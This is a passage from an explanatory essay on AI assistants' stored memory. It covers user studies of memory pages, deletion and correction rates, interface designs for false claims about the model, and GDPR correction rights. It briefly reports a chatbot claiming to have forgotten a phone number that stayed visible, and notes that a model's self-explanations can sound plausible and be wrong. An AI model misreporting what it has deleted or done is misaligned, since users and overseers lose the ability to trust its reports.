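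Only three of the 15 participants found the memory page. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, two deleted the conversation, and the rest did something else or nothing clear. With so few participants, the share of similar users who would find the page could plausibly be between about 7% and 45%. One participant asked the chatbot to forget a phone number and then checked whether it had. The participant responded "I don't believe it" when the chatbot said it no longer knew the number, which was still visible higher up in the chat.

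Asking the assistant to show or correct what it has stored is also unreliable. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie et al., 2026) compared five memory systems, all used by the same agent. One system carried out 47% of requests to delete a fact, another carried out 19%, and the other three carried out none. No system carried out more than 4% of requests to change a fact. When users asked what was stored on a subject, the agent's answers scored between 66% and 84% for completeness and accuracy.

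These were research setups, some of which had no way to act on a request to delete, so the rates are weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude. The test of changes was demanding. After a change, the agent also had to answer questions about other facts that depended on the changed one, giving the new answer without repeating the old. This is relevant to the teacher because telling an assistant that it can't send email is of little use if it still treats last month's letters as sent.

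Xu and colleagues also tested a different control, FENCE. Users choose categories of information in advance, such as health or family, and the software keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory. The researchers derived the 15 categories from 179 incidents that 146 people described in a survey. Of the 15 participants in the chatbot study, 12 found memory easier to understand in this version than in the ordinary one. Participants also rated this version as more usable and trustworthy, but the drop in mental effort was too small to be statistically reliable.

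None of the categories covers claims about the assistant. This is unsurprising because the survey asked what people wanted an AI to forget, and people have little reason to ask it to forget something they believe and find useful. A product could add such a category and turn it on for everyone, but it would need to exclude single statements. FENCE excludes whole conversations, so one remark about email would also keep the lab trip out of memory. Some participants objected to this all-or-nothing approach.

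*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that regulators could require companies to let users inspect and edit memory, with controls that aren't hidden in a settings menu. This would help users who are looking for those controls.

### When the user believes the entry

The teacher who still thinks the assistant sends email would read the entry, recognize it as their own statement, and leave it. They might even become more confident in it, since it now appears on an official-looking page that doesn't show it came from them. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot study in which showing people a chatbot's memory improved their opinion of the chatbot, while memory they couldn't see lowered it. The trust users gain from seeing the page could also make them more likely to believe its mistakes.

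As a rough estimate of what showing users their stored entries could achieve on its own, suppose 100 users each have one false entry about the assistant, and 40 of them no longer believe it. If a fifth of those 40 find the memory page, as in the chatbot study, and delete the entry, eight of the 100 entries disappear. If the page were impossible to miss, the number would rise to 40. The other 60 users still believe their entries and need information that the page doesn't contain.

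Some users also misunderstand how memory works, which affects whether they look for an entry. Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students and graduates in their twenties, for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025). Some thought an assistant's memory lasted only as long as one conversation. Others thought their chats went straight into the model's training, and many said they didn't know how memory worked. Someone who believes a new chat starts from nothing has no reason to check what carried over. They may also tell the assistant this, and the product could save "The assistant forgets everything between chats" as another false entry.

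### Four ways to show a claim about the model

| Design | What the teacher might see |
|---|---|
| Separate list | "Stored about this assistant: It sends your emails overnight. Source: your message of March 12." |
| Notice when saving | "Memory updated: This assistant sends your emails overnight. Keep or remove?" |
| Factual correction | "This assistant has no tool for sending email in your account, so it has not sent the letters you drafted here." |
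| Comparison | Two answers to "What can you do with my email?", one of them written without memory |

Claims about the model would be easier to find in a separate list than among dozens of facts about the user's job and diet. Naming the source of each claim would also show users which ones came from them. Some might then reconsider, but others would take the entry as proof that the assistant had listened.

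Notices about new memories reach users who never open the settings. ChatGPT has notified users of new saved memories since OpenAI's September 2024 update, and Claude shows a notice each time it saves something on a sensitive topic, if the user has allowed it to. Notices work well for jokes and passing guesses because the user still remembers what they meant. They work less well for memories the system writes in the background, when the user may be away. People also learn to dismiss notices that appear too often, so developers could reserve the most prominent ones for claims about the model.

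Both designs still ask the teacher to judge a claim they already accept. A factual correction tells them something they don't know. It should describe what the account can do, not the user's mistake, and mention the practical consequence, because the teacher cares more about unsent letters than about a wrong sentence in a database. Software, rather than the model, should write the correction from the account's tool list. Xu and colleagues make a similar recommendation for confirming that a memory is gone, since a model's explanation of its own behavior can sound plausible and be wrong. This design works best for claims about the assistant's abilities and identity. For "The assistant is conscious", the product has no fact to supply and could only note that the question is open and that the entry came from the user.

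ChatGPT users can already make a rough comparison by asking the same question in a regular chat and in an unpersonalized temporary one. If the answers differ, memory may be responsible, but the user still has to find out which answer, if either, is right. An unpersonalized chat also leaves out plugins, so if a plugin lets the assistant send email, a user could wrongly conclude from the temporary chat that it can't. A fairer comparison would remove only the memory entries.

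A product could combine these designs by checking each new claim against the tool list. It would show nothing for true claims, a correction for false ones, and a notice for those it can't check. The memory studies described here did not test whether a correction changes the teacher's mind.

### European rights of access and correction

Even when a product's own settings give people too little control, Article 15 of the GDPR lets them ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The company normally has a month to respond. Article 16 entitles them to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, for example with an added statement.

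A formal request can cover more than a settings page or export button. That could matter for ChatGPT, because recent exports seem to leave out memory entries. Anthropic says Claude's exports include all memory data.

These rights apply only to personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice reads this definition broadly, so it may cover even an entry about the assistant. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam, the court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The court therefore counted both the answers and the examiner's comments as the candidate's personal data.

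The stored memory "The assistant sends the user's emails overnight" is probably personal data on content alone, since it describes what happens to the user's emails. "The assistant is conscious" is less obvious because it doesn't mention the user. It may still qualify because it records the user's opinion and is stored under their account to shape the replies they receive. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court held that an opinion is closely linked to the person who expresses it. A line in the developer's system prompt that every user's assistant receives would not be any one user's personal data. The case did not concern AI memory, so applying it here is an inference.

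The wording of a stored entry affects how easily a user can have it corrected. The court in *Nowak* explained that wrong exam answers are not inaccurate data, because their purpose is to show what the candidate knew. By the same reasoning, "The user believes the assistant sends email" is accurate for as long as the user believes it. "The assistant sends the user's emails overnight" is easier to challenge, because the product uses it to answer questions about what has been sent. If an entry makes a contested claim, such as one about the assistant's consciousness, the user could ask the company to complete the entry by recording that the claim is an opinion.

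All of this depends on the user wanting the entry changed, and a teacher who believes the entry will not ask for a correction. Article 5 may matter more here, because it requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase personal data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve, whether or not anyone has complained. If an entry about the assistant is personal data, a company whose own tool list contradicts the entry arguably has a duty to correct it.
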